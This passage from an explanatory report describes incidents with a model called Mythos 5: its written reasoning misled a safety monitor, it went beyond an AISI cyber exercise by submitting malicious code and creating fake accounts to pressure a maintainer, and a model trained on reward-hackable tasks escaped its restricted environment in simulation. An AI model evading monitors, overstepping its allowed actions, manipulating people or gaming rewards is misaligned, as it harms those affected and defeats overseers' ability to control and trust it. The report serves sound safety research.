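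The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The same monitor flagged about 50% without the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

In a separate incident during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

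In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So even a reliable reading of the model's beliefs might not have predicted its actions. They found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour in tests seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

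Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training than it did in the language-switching case. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) suggested that flawed reinforcement learning tasks, which let a model earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test whether such tasks could have this effect, the company trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems, and none of the released models tested went as far.

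This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that such tasks caused Mythos 5's behaviour, and the September assessment found no single cause. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in 1.7 to 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes. They didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably didn't reward them directly.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular repair caused the improvement. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake.
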